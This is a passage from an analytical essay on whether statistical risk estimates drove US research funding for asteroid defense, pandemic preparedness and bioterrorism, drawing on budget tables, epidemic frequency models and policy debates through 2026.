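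That leaves $41 million for everything else, including the telescopes on the ground. NASA spent $40.5 million in 2014, so apart from two spacecraft, the budget has hardly grown in ten years, and inflation has reduced what it buys. Under NASA's 2025 plans, total spending on planetary defense was due to fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, when most of the work of building the space telescope would be over, although the hazard would be much the same.

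In 2023 Dreier extended the analysis in slides for a conference on planetary defense. The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* concluded that "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". Comets and close approaches led Congress to order studies and set targets, but those did not guarantee money. NASA itself requested most of the increases, when the search served another of its goals. Planetary defense struggled to compete with science for funding, and the outcome depended partly on individuals' efforts.

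### How much does Dreier's account prove?

Dreier studied one agency over about 15 years, and the growth came from only a few large increases. He works for a group that campaigns for planetary defense, and his conclusion that determined advocates make a difference suits such groups. The spending figures come from official documents, so his employment is less of a concern there than in his interpretation of motives. He infers Congress's motives for funding DART from the laboratory's location and its shortage of work.

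The budget documents are also weaker evidence than they look, because an agency writes its request to appeal to the White House and Congress. In 2010 it made sense to connect any programme with the president's plans for astronauts. The wording shows which argument NASA thought would work, but officials might still have wanted the search for its own sake and used the astronaut plans to seek money for it.

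The 2011 increase also has a rival explanation. In the 2008 appropriations act, Congress ordered a study of how to meet the 140-metre target. The National Research Council published the study as *Defending Planet Earth* in 2010, but its committee had delivered interim findings in August 2009, in time to influence the request. Dreier accepts that the study helped lay the foundation for more money, and the request cited it. But in his account, the 2014 increase had a new mission for astronauts behind it, and no new study of this kind.

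NASA no longer plans to send astronauts to an asteroid and is now preparing to return them to the Moon, but the search budget has stayed at around $40 million. If human spaceflight had been the only support for the search, the money should have gone when the plans changed. A need elsewhere in the agency may explain why a programme's budget rose, but not why it stayed at the higher level. Once the larger sum was in the budget, it became the starting point for the next year's negotiations.

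### Were the estimates a precondition?

The impact rate was much the same in 1983 and 2012, so it cannot explain why spending rose in 2012. Knowing the rate could still have been necessary for funding, because Congress might never have ordered a search if scientists had not known whether large impacts came every thousand years or every billion.

The records support a modest version of the claim that the numbers brought asteroid research its money. Brown's committee needed to know only that an impact was unlikely but would have vast consequences, and a rough rate from lunar craters was enough for that. Later work on the estimates helped to set the 140-metre target, which led to the National Research Council study that NASA cited when it asked for more money. This path from estimates to a budget request took seven years, and NASA's case for the money also relied on astronauts.

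The target also made failure visible. Members of Congress could ask every year what share of the asteroids NASA had found. At a House hearing in May 2025, according to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), the science committee's chairman complained that NASA had still found only 44 per cent, almost 20 years after the law. Advocates cannot hold an agency to a percentage in this way when the hazard has no known population.

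Spending more on a shrinking risk is sometimes rational, as a supporter of the legibility thesis could point out. The asteroids that are easiest to find are found first, and the small, dark ones that remain need better telescopes. The 2017 study still found a new survey worth its cost, and the government is now building a telescope to carry one out. However, the 2003 study had reached the same conclusion about a much cheaper survey, when the remaining risk looked higher, and NASA left its search budget at about $4 million. The calculation favoured a survey both times, so it cannot explain why the government paid for a telescope only after the second study.

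The asteroid case therefore suggests that a good estimate is not enough to win funding. It doesn't show whether an estimate is necessary, because one was available from the start.

### Did 2024 YR4 change any budget?

In early 2025 the calculated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032 briefly passed 1 per cent. Further observations soon ruled out a significant threat. The figure reflected uncertainty about one asteroid's orbit. Like the comet that struck Jupiter, 2024 YR4 drew attention to the hazard without changing the estimate of how often asteroids hit the Earth. On Dreier's account, it should have produced hearings and perhaps new policy, but little money.

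At the May 2025 hearing, a few months later, NASA's head of science described the asteroid to the subcommittee. The subcommittee's leaders praised the agency's work, but Democrats spent much of their time on the White House's plan to cut NASA's science budget by 47 per cent. The full request for 2026 spared NEO Surveyor, which was to receive $266.3 million. The rest of planetary defense was to receive $37.9 million, about $3 million less than in 2024. This part of the budget pays for finding and tracking new asteroids from the ground, so any effect of 2024 YR4 ought to have appeared there first.

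Congress gave NEO Surveyor slightly more than the White House had requested. The House bill matched the request exactly, according to a summary by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2025). The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that the final law, signed in January 2026, gave the telescope $300 million. The asteroid may have helped to win the extra $34 million, but Congress was restoring money across NASA's science programme at the time. Its increase over the request was 13 per cent for NEO Surveyor and 86 per cent for science as a whole.

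The 2027 budget is unfinished. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee's spring bill set aside $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor to keep its launch on schedule. That is less than the telescope received for 2026. In mid-November, the Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026) reported that the government was running on stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December, and that a final budget would probably have to wait for the new Congress.

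The White House's request for 2027 would again cut NASA science by almost half and again spare NEO Surveyor. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, attributes this to the mission being close to launch after years of spending under earlier administrations. The request also spares the Roman Space Telescope, built for astronomy, and Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, which are at a similar stage but have nothing to do with protecting the Earth. NEO Surveyor's protection therefore may not mean that officials now see asteroid defence as too important to cut.

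## How good is the historical record of pandemics, and has research money followed it?

Officials and chroniclers have been counting deaths from epidemics for centuries, so pandemics have a record of losses as well as events. Asteroids have no such record of losses, so researchers have to model how many people an impact would kill. If records like those for pandemics bring in research money, pandemic research should have been funded fairly steadily.

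### Estimating a rate from past epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled a list of 476 epidemics since 1600 for *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They fitted a statistical curve only to the 395 up to 1945, because vaccines and modern treatments cut many later epidemics short. They also left out epidemics that were still active, including HIV/AIDS and COVID-19.

They measured each epidemic by its intensity, which is the number of deaths per year divided by the world's population when it began. The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year, assuming that it killed 32 million. COVID-19 had an intensity of 0.33 over its first 72 weeks. To estimate how often an epidemic exceeds a given intensity, they used a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme events. With their fitted values it is:

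H(i) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−0.71)

Here H is the share of epidemics more intense than i, and 0.38 is the share of epidemics that exceeded a minimum intensity of 0.001, equivalent to about 8,000 deaths a year today. On this curve, about one epidemic in 40 is at least as intense as COVID-19, and about one in 280 at least as intense as the 1918 pandemic.

The yearly probability also depends on how many epidemics occur each year, which has varied ninefold since 1600. To estimate the present-day risk, Marani and colleagues used the count from 2000 to 2019. Their results imply roughly two epidemics every three years, and one as intense as COVID-19 every 59 years on average. A pandemic like that of 1918 would occur once in 400 years, compared with once in 91 years at the rate of new epidemics around 1918.

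The 59-year estimate is probably too low. The curve describes epidemics that ran their course without modern medicine, while lockdowns and contact tracing reduced deaths from COVID-19. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without such measures. If that were true worldwide, an equivalent uncontrolled epidemic would occur once in 209 years, and a person who lived to 100 would have a 38 per cent chance of experiencing one.

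### Expected deaths and losses

In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) used a method from the insurance industry to calculate an expected annual loss for influenza alone. They estimated that moderate pandemics kill an average of 0.05 people per 10,000 each year and severe ones 0.93. In a world of about 7.35 billion people, that is 720,000 expected deaths a year, about 95 per cent of them from severe pandemics. Their historical example of a severe pandemic is the one in 1918.

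They put the expected loss at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of global income. Only about $80 billion of this is lost income. Most of the rest is the value they placed on the deaths, based on studies of how much people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of dying. Only 28,000 of the expected deaths would be in high-income countries, so a rich government that counted only its own citizens would see a much smaller problem.

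Another approach is to simulate pandemics that have not happened. For *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023), Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated the coming year 100,000 times, with viruses jumping from animals to people and spreading along travel routes. They estimated that influenza and new coronaviruses would kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, and that an event that killed as many people as COVID-19 had a 2–3 per cent chance of starting in any year. Most of the team worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and outsiders cannot check much of the model because its code is proprietary.

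### What weakens the record?

The main difficulty is that the rarest pandemics account for most of the expected deaths. On Marani and colleagues' curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times rarer. If epidemics last equally long, each tenfold step up in intensity therefore adds about twice as many expected deaths as the step below. The total would grow without limit if the world's population were not finite.

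Fan and colleagues used a curve that falls more steeply. On their curve, a tenfold rise in severity makes a pandemic about 21 times rarer, so each tenfold step adds about half as much to the expected loss as the one before. The expected loss depends heavily on the choice of curve, and four centuries of data contain too few extreme events to show which curve is right. Astronomers, by contrast, could count the asteroids that accounted for most of the expected loss from impacts.

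Early death counts are poor. Estimates for the 1918 pandemic range from 20 million to 100 million. Fan and colleagues point out that the lowest figure is implausible, because India had 18 per cent of the world's population and 14 million people died there alone. Marani and colleagues had numerical death tolls for only 182 of their 395 epidemics. They tested their results by varying each epidemic's intensity by up to 50 per cent in either direction, a narrower range than the estimates for 1918 span.

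Modern death counts can also be very inaccurate. Countries reported 5.42 million deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, but the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.8 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. Marani and colleagues used reported deaths and published a return time of 59 years for COVID-19. If the true intensity was 2.7 times as high, as the WHO estimate suggests, their curve would give a return time of about 120 years.

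The conditions that produced the record have changed too. Antibiotics and vaccines should make a repeat of 1918 less deadly, while air travel spreads infections faster. In 2003 one person with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) infected ten others at a Hong Kong hotel. Six of them flew abroad, and within days there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. Marani and colleagues think new diseases could emerge three times as often within decades. They estimate that a pandemic like that of 1918 would then come every 127 years instead of every 400.

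As a result, estimates of the chance of another 1918 vary widely. The insurance model that Fan and colleagues drew on gives 0.5–1 per cent a year, Marani and colleagues estimate 0.25 per cent, and a 2017 influenza study by Madhav and other modellers gives less than 0.02 per cent. The figures differ partly because "another 1918" is defined differently. The insurance model estimates how often a similar virus would strike a world with modern medicine, where it would kill a projected 21–33 million people. The 2017 study estimates how often a pandemic would kill the same share of humanity as in 1918, which today would mean more than 80 million deaths.

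Pandemics therefore have a frequency record, which gives a much rougher estimate than the one for asteroids but is good enough to show that the expected loss is very large. Even the 2017 study's figure of 230,000 expected deaths a year is more than a thousand times the 180 casualties a year that NASA's team estimated for asteroids, also in 2017.

### Money after each outbreak

Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated the cost of a pandemic well before the US government spent much on preparing for one. In *The economic impact of pandemic influenza in the United States*, Meltzer, Cox and Fukuda (1999) projected that the next influenza pandemic would kill between 89,000 and 207,000 Americans and cost $71–167 billion, excluding disruption to commerce. They also found that vaccinating 60 per cent of the population would bring the highest economic return, but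 might take too long once a pandemic had started. This was a good argument for research into faster vaccine production, but no large programme followed for six years.

The money came in emergency laws, usually during an outbreak. The table separates what the White House asked for from what Congress provided.

| Occasion | White House request | Provided by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Avian influenza, 2005–06 | $7.1 billion | $6.1 billion, in two laws |
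| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | $1.5 billion at first | $7.7 billion, including $5.8 billion conditional on need |
| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| COVID-19, first law, March 2020 | $2.5 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Future pandemics, 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years | None of it |

The 2005 request is the hardest to explain with the legibility thesis. Avian influenza had killed fewer than 100 people and was not spreading easily between humans, so the record contained no new pandemic. The request came two months after Hurricane Katrina, when officials had good reason to fear looking unprepared again. Its largest item was $2.8 billion to develop faster ways of making vaccine in cell cultures, a need that Meltzer and colleagues' figures had suggested in 1999.

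Most of the later emergency money paid for response rather than research, so the totals greatly overstate research funding. In 2009 the money went largely on buying and distributing vaccine. The 2014 Ebola law gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, $238 million out of $5.4 billion, or about 4 per cent. The first COVID-19 law gave the NIH $836 million out of $8.3 billion, or about 10 per cent.

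Little of the money lasted. Zika spread in 2016, when the West African Ebola epidemic had barely ended. Congress took more than seven months to act on the White House's funding request, and in the meantime officials moved unspent Ebola money to the Zika response.

The $88.2 billion sometimes quoted as annual US spending on pandemics was a 2022 request for funding over five years, an average of $17.6 billion a year. About $12 billion of the total was for NIH research. Congress turned the request down while Americans were still dying of COVID-19, and after Marani and colleagues had published their estimates.

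Annual budgets are a better guide to research than emergency laws. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, received about $5.9 billion for fiscal 2020, in a law passed before anyone knew of COVID-19. By early 2026 its budget was $6.6 billion, according to HealthDay's *NIH Institute Told To Drop ‘Biodefense’ and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (2026). That rise of about 12 per cent in six years is less than inflation. About a third of the budget, or $2.2 billion, goes to research on emerging infectious diseases, though this includes some work on chemical and radiation threats. Part of this programme grew out of fears of biological attack.

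### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA technology, used in two of the main COVID-19 vaccines, lets developers adapt a vaccine quickly to a new virus. Two months earlier, officials had paused the work of the two-year-old White House pandemic office. HealthDay reported that NIAID staff were told in February 2026 to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's website.

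The NIH's leaders said that NIAID would now concentrate on the infectious diseases that Americans "currently face". This prioritizes diseases that cause deaths every year over those that may cause none for decades and then kill millions. Officials can compare the two by estimating the expected annual loss from each, but nothing in the leaders' published explanation suggests that they did so.

Congress has resisted much of the White House's effort to cut health spending. In 2025 the White House tried to cut tens of billions of dollars from the NIH, the CDC and other health agencies. Faust (2026), a physician, reports in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again* that Congress rejected that plan and looked certain to reject the next one. For 2027 the White House asked for a $5.2 billion cut to the NIH, but the House Appropriations Committee approved a 0.2 per cent increase,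 according to Rock-Torcivia (2026) in *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC*. The same bill would spend more on the national stockpile and on Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against biological and other threats, but would cut $237 million from hospital preparedness. The House and Senate had not agreed on a final budget by mid-November.

However, an appropriation does not guarantee a set amount of research. The White House budget office has required the NIH to pay the full cost of some multi-year grants at the start, which leaves less money for new ones. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Tammy Baldwin said this had reduced the number of new research grants by 22 per cent (Becker's Hospital Review, *NIH director testifies on staff turnover, funding cuts before Senate committee*). The NIH had 7,400 fewer grants in fiscal 2026 than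 the year before (CIDRAP, *NIH sees 7,400 fewer grants during fiscal year 2026*). Both figures cover all medical research, so the reduction in pandemic research could be larger or smaller.

Funding for other countries' defences against pandemics is also less secure. KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 National Security, Department of State* (2026) puts funding for global health security at $615.6 million in fiscal 2026. Neither the White House's request for 2027 nor the House bill specifies an amount. Most of this money helps countries detect and contain outbreaks, so a cut would mainly affect preparedness rather than research.

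### Could each outbreak have changed the estimate enough?

Emergency money for pandemic research arrived and ran out within a few years, while the rate of pandemics changes over decades, too slowly to explain those swings in funding. Madhav and colleagues call this funding pattern "panic and neglect" and blame it partly on a lack of probability estimates, which is the legibility thesis applied to pandemics. They also note that the benefits of preparing for rare events are often invisible, and a better estimate would not change that.

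A defender of the legibility thesis could reply that each outbreak is new evidence. COVID-19 showed that a coronavirus could cause a severe pandemic, and Madhav and colleagues' figure of 2.5 million expected deaths a year is about eleven times the 2017 study's estimate of 230,000. Such a large rise in the estimated risk would justify a lot of new spending.

Most of that increase may have little to do with COVID-19, though. The 2017 figure covered only influenza, and the later model added coronaviruses, corrected for unreported deaths and updated the population data. Coronaviruses were already a known threat after SARS in 2003. Marani and colleagues used COVID-19 only to choose which intensity to look up on their curve, and someone with their data could have calculated the same curve in 2019.

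Before COVID-19, the World Bank had estimated that a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 would reduce global output by about 5 per cent. Output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, although COVID-19 killed a far smaller share of the population than the 1918 pandemic. Officials could reasonably have concluded that even a moderate pandemic costs much more than they had thought, perhaps several times more. A lasting revision of that kind should have raised NIAID's regular budget, but that budget did not keep up with inflation.

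The timing is a further problem, because Congress passed the first COVID-19 law six days before the WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic, and long before anyone published a revised long-run rate of pandemics. By then the chance of a pandemic that year had risen from a few per cent to near certainty, which made the surge in response money rational. It was a weaker reason for a surge in research, since much of that research takes years and will be useful mainly in later pandemics, whose probability had hardly changed.

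New evidence also cannot explain the lapses in funding. The legibility thesis could account for them only if the estimated risk had fallen after each outbreak. Instead, Madhav and colleagues published a higher estimate in 2023, and two years later the government was cancelling vaccine research. Elections and changed priorities explain those cuts better than any change in the estimated risk.

The estimates had more influence on a smaller programme. The Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks, came from a proposal by a G20 panel. One of the panel's three chairs was Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and one of the three economists who had estimated the $500 billion annual loss in 2017. In her foreword to Madhav and colleagues' paper, Victoria Fan, another of those economists, describes the newer risk estimates as essential to work on how the fund should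 allocate its money. The 2017 estimate gave its advocates an argument to use once COVID-19 made governments willing to listen, but it had not been enough to create such a fund before the pandemic.

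## How did bioterrorism research win billions with almost no record of attacks?

Pandemics have killed millions of people, yet US research money for them has come and gone. Bioterrorism, by contrast, killed no Americans in the twentieth century, as Leitenberg (2009) points out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*. Starting a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone mailed about half a dozen letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died. Three years later the US government was spending about $3 billion a year on research into defences against biological weapons, five times as much as before.

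On this record alone, bioterrorism would have looked like a very small hazard. Five deaths in a century is 0.05 a year, so valuing each death at $10 million gives an expected annual loss of $500,000. That figure excludes the cost of cleaning contaminated buildings and giving antibiotics to 30,000 people. It also excludes the risk of a larger attack, on which the case for spending billions depended.

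### How much money, and when

NIAID, the NIH's infectious disease institute, became the main civilian funder. Ten years after the anthrax letters, Leonard Cole wrote in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center that NIAID's biodefense research budget had grown from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year since 2004. The 2001 budget was probably smaller. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*, compiled mainly from agencies' budget documents, lists only $53 million for this research across the whole NIH in fiscal 2001. About $200 million fits fiscal 2002, which began in the middle of the attacks.

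| Fiscal year | Events | All federal spending on biological weapons defence | Research, including new laboratories | NIH research programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Dark Winter, a simulated attack | $1.3 billion | $0.6 billion | $53 million |
| 2002 | Response to the anthrax letters | $5.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $198 million |
| 2003 | – | $5.6 billion | $2.6 billion | $810 million |
| 2004 | Project BioShield; president orders risk assessments | $7.2 billion | $3.1 billion | $1,821 million |
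| 2005 | – | $9.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $1,593 million |
| 2006 | First risk assessment completed | $6.7 billion | $3.2 billion | $1,604 million |
| 2007 (estimate) | – | $6.2 billion | $3.0 billion | $1,610 million |
| 2008 (request) | Scientists reject the risk assessment | $6.8 billion | $3.3 billion | $1,628 million |

The totals for 2004 and 2005 include $3.4 billion for Project BioShield, the fund for buying drugs and vaccines. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for it over ten years. The first contract, worth $877 million, went to VaxGen, a small company that had never made a successful vaccine. The government cancelled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed its deadlines. Cole blames the government's haste to show progress.

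In 2006 Congress passed a broader law on public health emergencies, which led to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). BARDA helps companies develop medical products for all kinds of emergencies, including natural outbreaks. For several years its budget came from the BioShield fund. The government also moved $304 million from that fund to NIAID and $137 million to work on pandemic influenza. According to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*, BARDA awarded $959 million between 2010 and 2019 for developing antibiotics, which doctors need even without a bioterrorist attack.

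Much of the rest of the biodefense budget also served other purposes. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $78.8 billion of civilian biodefense funding from fiscal 2001 through the 2014 request. Only $13.9 billion went to programmes devoted solely to biodefense. Of the $6.69 billion requested for 2014, 88 per cent was for programmes that also had goals such as hospital readiness or basic research on infection, including NIAID's biodefense research.

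Congress therefore did not spend $78.8 billion on bioterrorism alone. But even $13.9 billion is about $1 billion a year, a large sum for a hazard that had killed five people. The mixed programmes also owed much of their growth to the attacks. The 2001 attacks "propelled" the government to expand biodefense research, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a ten-year review from NIAID.

In 2005, 758 microbiologists signed a letter to the NIH director complaining that biodefense spending was diverting funds from public health research. The NIH director and Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, denied this. Cole cites a review of the dispute that found the budget figures too "convoluted" to settle the question.

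NIAID's biodefense budget also lasted. It stayed between $1.6 billion and $1.7 billion until 2009, then dropped to about $1.3 billion and remained there through the 2014 request. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, attribute the sustained funding to support from both parties in Congress and from Presidents Bush and Obama. Unlike most pandemic funding, this money was part of an agency's regular annual budget.

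### What took the place of a frequency record?

The numbers officials had before 2001 were counts of countries with offensive biological weapons programmes. The US government said that four countries had such programmes in 1972, when an international treaty banned them. Its estimate rose to ten in 1989, twelve in 1997 and thirteen in July 2001. The hazard seemed to be growing, although a count of programmes does not measure how often anyone will use the weapons.

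By 2008 the government had apparently lowered its estimate to six, and Leitenberg argues that the earlier increase had probably never happened. He also found no evidence that any state had helped terrorists obtain such weapons. Yet federal spending, excluding BioShield and a one-off payment to the postal service, stayed at roughly $6.5 billion a year from 2004, whereas the legibility thesis implies that a revision this large should have reduced it.

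Vulnerability studies were another substitute. They estimate how much harm an attack would do, but not whether anyone is able or likely to carry it out. In July 2008 Jeffrey Runge, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that he would illustrate "the current biological threat environment" with the modelled effects of an attack on Providence, Rhode Island. Leitenberg objected that the model contained no information about any actual threat. Before the anthrax letters, Congress's auditors had complained that the government was spending money on bioterrorism without a comprehensive assessment of the threat. Leitenberg writes that the government still did not produce one when spending rose.

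The best-known substitute for a record of attacks was an exercise held at Andrews Air Force Base on 22–23 June 2001. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* describes how former senior officials played members of the National Security Council responding to a smallpox attack on the United States. Their three mock meetings covered two weeks of a growing epidemic, and journalists were among the observers. The organisers acknowledge that the inputs to their epidemic model were fictional. Lakoff's *Unprepared* explains that advocates of biodefense needed another way to persuade officials that the danger was serious, because such an attack had never happened and its likelihood was "difficult if not impossible to assess".

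It is hard to tell how much Dark Winter contributed to the budget. Leitenberg reports that it influenced Vice President Dick Cheney, whose office was the driving force behind the administration's emphasis on bioterrorism. But Cheney was also reacting to the September attacks and the letters, and reportedly came to believe that he might soon be a victim himself. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) describes bioterrorism as largely confined to narrow policy circles until the letters put it in the news every day. The exercise probably mattered most because it shaped how officials interpreted the letters. Five deaths could have been treated as an isolated crime, but officials who had followed Dark Winter had already imagined a far worse attack.

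### Scenarios as a kind of evidence

Social scientists Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff have studied how governments come to rely on imagined disasters. In *Enacting catastrophe*, Collier (2008) calls the method "enactment". Planners start with an event that may never have happened and work out what it would do to particular people, buildings and services, whereas governments' more familiar statistical knowledge comes from counting what has happened to a population. Collier traces the method from US planning for nuclear attack in the late 1940s, through models of natural hazards in the 1960s and 1970s, to assessments of the risk of terrorism.

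Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, argues that governments turn to preparedness when they cannot manage a threat through insurance because nobody can calculate its probability. Collier and Lakoff (2015), in *Vital Systems Security*, trace this approach to the early twentieth century, when planners recognised how much people depended on linked systems such as electricity, water and transport. Planners can look for weak points in a water supply without knowing how likely an attack is.

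An exercise like Dark Winter can estimate how much damage an attack would do but not how likely one is, and calculating an expected annual loss requires both. Asteroid researchers could combine modelled deaths with an impact rate, but Dark Winter's organisers had no comparable rate for attacks. The exercise could persuade officials that an attack would be terrible, but it gave them no way to choose between a budget of $1 billion and one of $10 billion. The results of such exercises also depend on the scenario writer's assumptions, and advocates have a reason to choose frightening ones.

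An exercise may still reveal that two agencies each expect the other to distribute vaccine, which is worth correcting whether an attack is likely or fairly unlikely. But exercises are much weaker support for a research programme costing billions, because the same money could be spent on fighting diseases that are already killing people.

### The risk assessment came after the money

In April 2004 President Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years, partly to help set research priorities. According to an interim review from the National Academies, the department completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment on 31 January 2006 and published the report that October. By then the government had already spent more than $28 billion on defence against biological weapons in fiscal years 2001 to 2005.

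The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Its analysts used an event tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study reactor failures. The tree branched from a terrorist's decision to attack, through each later step, to the consequences. Dozens of specialists estimated the probabilities of the steps, a method called expert elicitation, and computer models estimated the casualties. For each path through the tree, the analysts multiplied the probabilities together and then by the casualties.

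The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), members of the review committee, summarised their case in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They wrote that the detail gave an illusion of precision, judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk, and said that it should not be the foundation for later ones.

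Parnell and colleagues' main objection was that the analysts had treated terrorists like earthquakes, with a fixed probability for each choice. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of choosing method A and a 10 per cent chance of choosing method B, and either would kill 1,000 people. If a government develops a perfect defence against A and the probabilities stay fixed, expected deaths from an attack fall from 1,000 to 100. But an attacker who knows about the defence will choose B, and expected deaths stay at 1,000. Parnell's group wanted models that work out the attacker's best choice instead of asking experts to guess it.

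They also argued, less convincingly, that experts using this method before 11 September 2001 would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and weapon, and that multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. That is true of that one scenario, but if the experts had given each of 100 equally harmful scenarios a 1 per cent chance, the small risks would have added up to the full risk. The method goes wrong when analysts leave scenarios out or judge each one separately without adding up the risks.

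The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments. The dispute does not appear to have threatened the budget. The National Research Council committee that rejected the government's formal estimate of the risk still called a biological attack by terrorists "arguably the most important homeland security challenge of our era" in its report.

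A defender of the legibility thesis could say that the president wanted the assessment to help decide how to divide the money among threats. Numbers could influence that choice even if they had no effect on the total. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they did, because the department classified most of the results. Auditors did find cases where the numbers seem to have had little influence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Defense Department had received about $6 billion since 2001 to develop drugs, vaccines and other medical defences, but had not updated its list of priority threats as required.

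Agencies also submit separate budget requests, which makes an overall calculation unlikely. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018), the White House budget office sends Congress no analysis of biodefense spending as a whole. When the government later adopted a national strategy covering natural, accidental and deliberate threats, GAO found that there was no documented method for analysing the data agencies were supposed to collect, and that officials were unsure how decisions would be made.

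### Would a crude estimate have moved the money?

Lynn Klotz, a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thought that even rough probabilities would have led to different choices. In *Casting a Wider Net for Countermeasure R&D Funding Decisions* (2008), he proposed putting bioterrorism, pandemic influenza and everyday infectious diseases into a single risk assessment. He accepted that some of the numbers would be guesses, but argued that writing them down would break a decision into its parts and let people see where they disagreed.

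Klotz noted that the NIH spent $1.77 billion on biodefense research in fiscal 2006 and $3.1 billion on all other infectious diseases except HIV/AIDS. Those other diseases killed about 160,000 Americans a year, so the NIH was spending roughly $19,000 on research for each death. At that rate, bioterrorism would have to kill about 91,000 Americans a year, or a million every 11 years, to justify its $1.77 billion. Klotz considered attacks on anything like this scale quite unlikely in any given year.

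Spending per death is a crude standard, because a dollar of research may save more lives against one hazard than another. The two budgets also overlap, because much biodefense research helps against natural disease. But even if half the biodefense money were counted toward the other diseases, the rest would by this standard still match about 36,000 expected deaths a year. Klotz's conclusion requires only confidence that expected deaths from attacks are well below that number, not a precise probability of attack.

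Gerald Epstein, a security analyst, replied that comparing deaths leaves out other things governments are trying to protect, because "security entails more than public health". He argued that a biological attack could threaten a country's sovereignty and freedom of action. If an enemy could deter the United States from acting abroad by threatening an attack, it would do harm without carrying one out. Klotz agreed that effects other than deaths mattered and that the budget accurately reflected policymakers' values, but he did not think the policymakers were responding rationally to the threat.

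Epstein's reply explains why a government might spend more on preventing a murder than an accident, but not how much more. Without some limit, an appeal to security could justify almost any sum, so a probability would still help check whether the extra weight on security was reasonable.

Leitenberg criticised the programme more broadly, arguing that officials and advocates had exaggerated the danger for years and that the spending had created institutes, contractors and congressional supporters with an interest in continuing it. He compared the five deaths from bioterrorism with about 99,000 a year from infections caught in US hospitals. He also reviewed terrorist groups' known attempts to use biological weapons and found that they had mostly failed through lack of basic skill.

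### Does an adaptive enemy make the past irrelevant?

Supporters of biodefense had good reason not to rely on past frequency, because terrorists, unlike asteroids, look for weaknesses. A long period without attacks might mean that nobody is interested, or that someone is still preparing. Cole points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that few people would conclude from this that the threat of nuclear attack is negligible.

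Leitenberg accepted that terrorists make choices, but thought that modelling them as capable, adaptive opponents assumed abilities that no known group had. In his view the one really capable attacker was the person who sent the anthrax letters. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, who had worked for decades as a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, as the person behind the letters, the most serious attack on record. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

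Leitenberg also used the adaptation argument against its supporters. If terrorists respond to a country's defences, they may also respond to its fears. He quotes a 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, said the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. One message is weak evidence, and al-Qaeda's project failed, but research on natural hazards does not carry this risk at all. The expansion also gave many more people access to dangerous material. Cole cites estimates of about 700 workers with access before the anthrax letters and more than 14,000 by 2008, though he considers it overwrought to claim that the country became less safe overall.

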